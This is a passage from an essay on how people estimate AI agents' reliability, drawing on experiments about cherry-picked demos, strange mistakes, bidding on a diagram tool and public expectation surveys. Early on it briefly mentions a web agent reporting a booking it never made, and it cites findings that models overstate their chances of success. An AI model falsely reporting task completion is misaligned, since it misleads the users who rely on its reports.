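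Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational to judge an AI's ability completely afresh for each task, which seems too strict. Better models tend to be better at many things, so it makes sense to carry over some of that judgment from one task to another. This becomes a mistake when the tasks have little in common. A user who has had hundreds of good answers from a chatbot may expect its browser mode to be just as dependable, although answering a question doesn't involve using a calendar or waiting for a button to load.

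These participants also always found out whether the assistant had been right, an advantage that users of web agents often lack. When an agent reports a booking it never made, its user can mistake the failure for a success and judge the agent's ability by it.

### Strange mistakes and frequent mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to different kinds of failure, using real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed only answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a person might mistakenly explain where to install the seat, but would not recommend baby food.

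The 454 participants who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimates of the chatbot Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the 451 who saw the understandable ones, and their trust fell by 75 percent more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a set of parenting articles, 39 percent of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the second. Only about 6 people in the first group (1.3 percent) and 15 in the second (3.3 percent) went on to use it, so the effect on use is much less certain.

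Web agents make many strange mistakes, such as logging out immediately after logging in. A person who did that would seem too unreliable to trust with a booking, but for an agent it might be an isolated fault that is a poor guide to how it handles other pages.

A newer experiment found no clear penalty for failing at easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid $0.50 times the chance of success they expect, so the bids give a rough estimate of how well people thought the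 tool would work.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

The success rate people had seen fell by 40 points across these groups, from 90 to 50 percent, but the implied estimate fell by only 12 points. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and many probably doubted they would do it well, which would partly explain the low bids and the small drop in the estimate. Even so, the result fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found.

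People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw failures on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. This conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux, possibly because participants here saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to draw conclusions from any single failure. If so, publishing the number of attempts would give viewers of a demonstration the success rate and also make them less impressed by one striking case. Nobody appears to have tested this with recordings of web agents.

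### Do viewers allow for missing takes?

Anthis and colleagues showed participants every attempt, and Biswas and colleagues showed them the result of every round, so these experiments didn't hide results the way a launch video does. Psychologists use the term *selection neglect* for treating chosen examples as a fair sample. It plausibly describes how people watch demonstrations, but these experiments can't confirm that.

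The two errors would partly offset each other. In the earlier calculation for demonstrations, a success picked from ten takes justified an estimate of 54 percent, and an unselected success justified 67 percent. A viewer who starts at 50 percent, ignores the selection and updates half as much as Bayes' rule requires would end up at about 58 percent. That is about 4 points too high, compared with 13 points for a viewer who ignores the selection but updates fully.

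The closest evidence on videos comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which used short videos to present language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos changed what people believed about the models' mental capacities and, to some extent, how much people relied on the models. However, these videos explained language models rather than showing recordings of a system at work.

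Researchers could directly test whether people treat a demonstration as a fair sample of an AI's performance. They could show everyone the same clip of a successful booking, tell one group that it was the only take, tell another that seven of ten takes had failed, and tell a third nothing. If the third group's estimates of the AI's reliability matched those of the first, it would mean people do treat the clip as a fair sample.

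Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed isn't a dependable substitute for measuring its success rate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may predict their own success better.

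### What the public thinks AI can do

A large survey found that ordinary people do not think AI can already do far more than its developers think it can. This suggests that selected demonstrations have not badly misled the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, who work with AI every day. A Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, gives the details. In August 2026, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

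The public and staff had similar views of what AI could already do, but 39 percent of the public and 91 percent of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that the public is deceived, but it has limits. The survey left out people who answered "don't know", who made up 12 to 21 percent of the public depending on the question, and staff did not have that option. Similar averages can also hide large individual errors, because overestimates and underestimates of AI can cancel out. Finally, the public and Anthropic's staff could agree and both be wrong.

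The questions also weren't designed to measure reliability. Someone who has seen an agent book one table and an engineer who knows that the agent fails one time in five might both reasonably say that AI can book tables, but they would expect very different results from their next ten bookings.

In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Claude users said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage data for their occupations suggested. They may be overestimating what AI can do, or using it in ways the data don't capture.

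Other surveys mostly cover different questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds wide gaps between experts and the public on where AI is heading, which fits the disagreement about 2030 but doesn't show how people judge AI's present ability. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans on their hopes and fears about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asserts that most people find AI "only modestly useful", like a cleverer Google search, but this is commentary without survey figures. If the claim is true, underestimating AI could be at least as common as being misled by a launch video.

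### Shared failures and old impressions

A clip of an agent failing is also a selected example. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time on a million tasks a day still fails 10,000 times a day, so somebody can always post one of the funnier failures. The arithmetic for selected successes applies in reverse. If a viewer's initial estimate of the success rate is 50 percent, one unselected failure should lower it to 33 percent, but a failure picked from ten attempts should lower it only to 46 percent, and one picked from thousands should barely change it.

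People may react more strongly to these clips of failures than to successes, since the survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that wrong answers change more minds than right ones. The choice of clips probably adds to this, because people share strange failures, such as a map with a baseball stadium in the Gulf of Mexico, rather than ones any person might have made. If Dreyfuss and Raux are right, the mistakes that spread furthest online are also the ones from which people conclude too much.

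Older research found that people also judged simpler software harshly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which people became especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. But it also cites a 2026 experiment in which people with unreliable AI advice were three times less accurate and twice as confident, so seeing an AI at work doesn't always make people wary. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that judging AI by human standards could explain both reactions, because it leads people to overrate a system after an impressive success and underrate it after a silly mistake.

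Impressions also go out of date. Suppose a user gave an early agent ten tasks and it completed three. A year later, its successor completes nine out of ten. Starting from the same uniform prior as before, a user who judges the new agent only by its own results would estimate its success rate at 83 percent. A user who thinks of both agents as "the AI" and pools all 20 results would estimate 59 percent. Slow updating would make the second user take even longer to catch up. No experiment seems to have tracked people's beliefs across model releases, so it is unclear how common this is, but the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues measured makes it likely.

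A bad impression can also last because it stops people from collecting new evidence. Some participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues no longer gave their agent certain tasks, so they would not have found out if an update had made it able to do them. Someone who expects too much will at least try the agent, and a failed booking should soon lower their estimate if they notice the failure.
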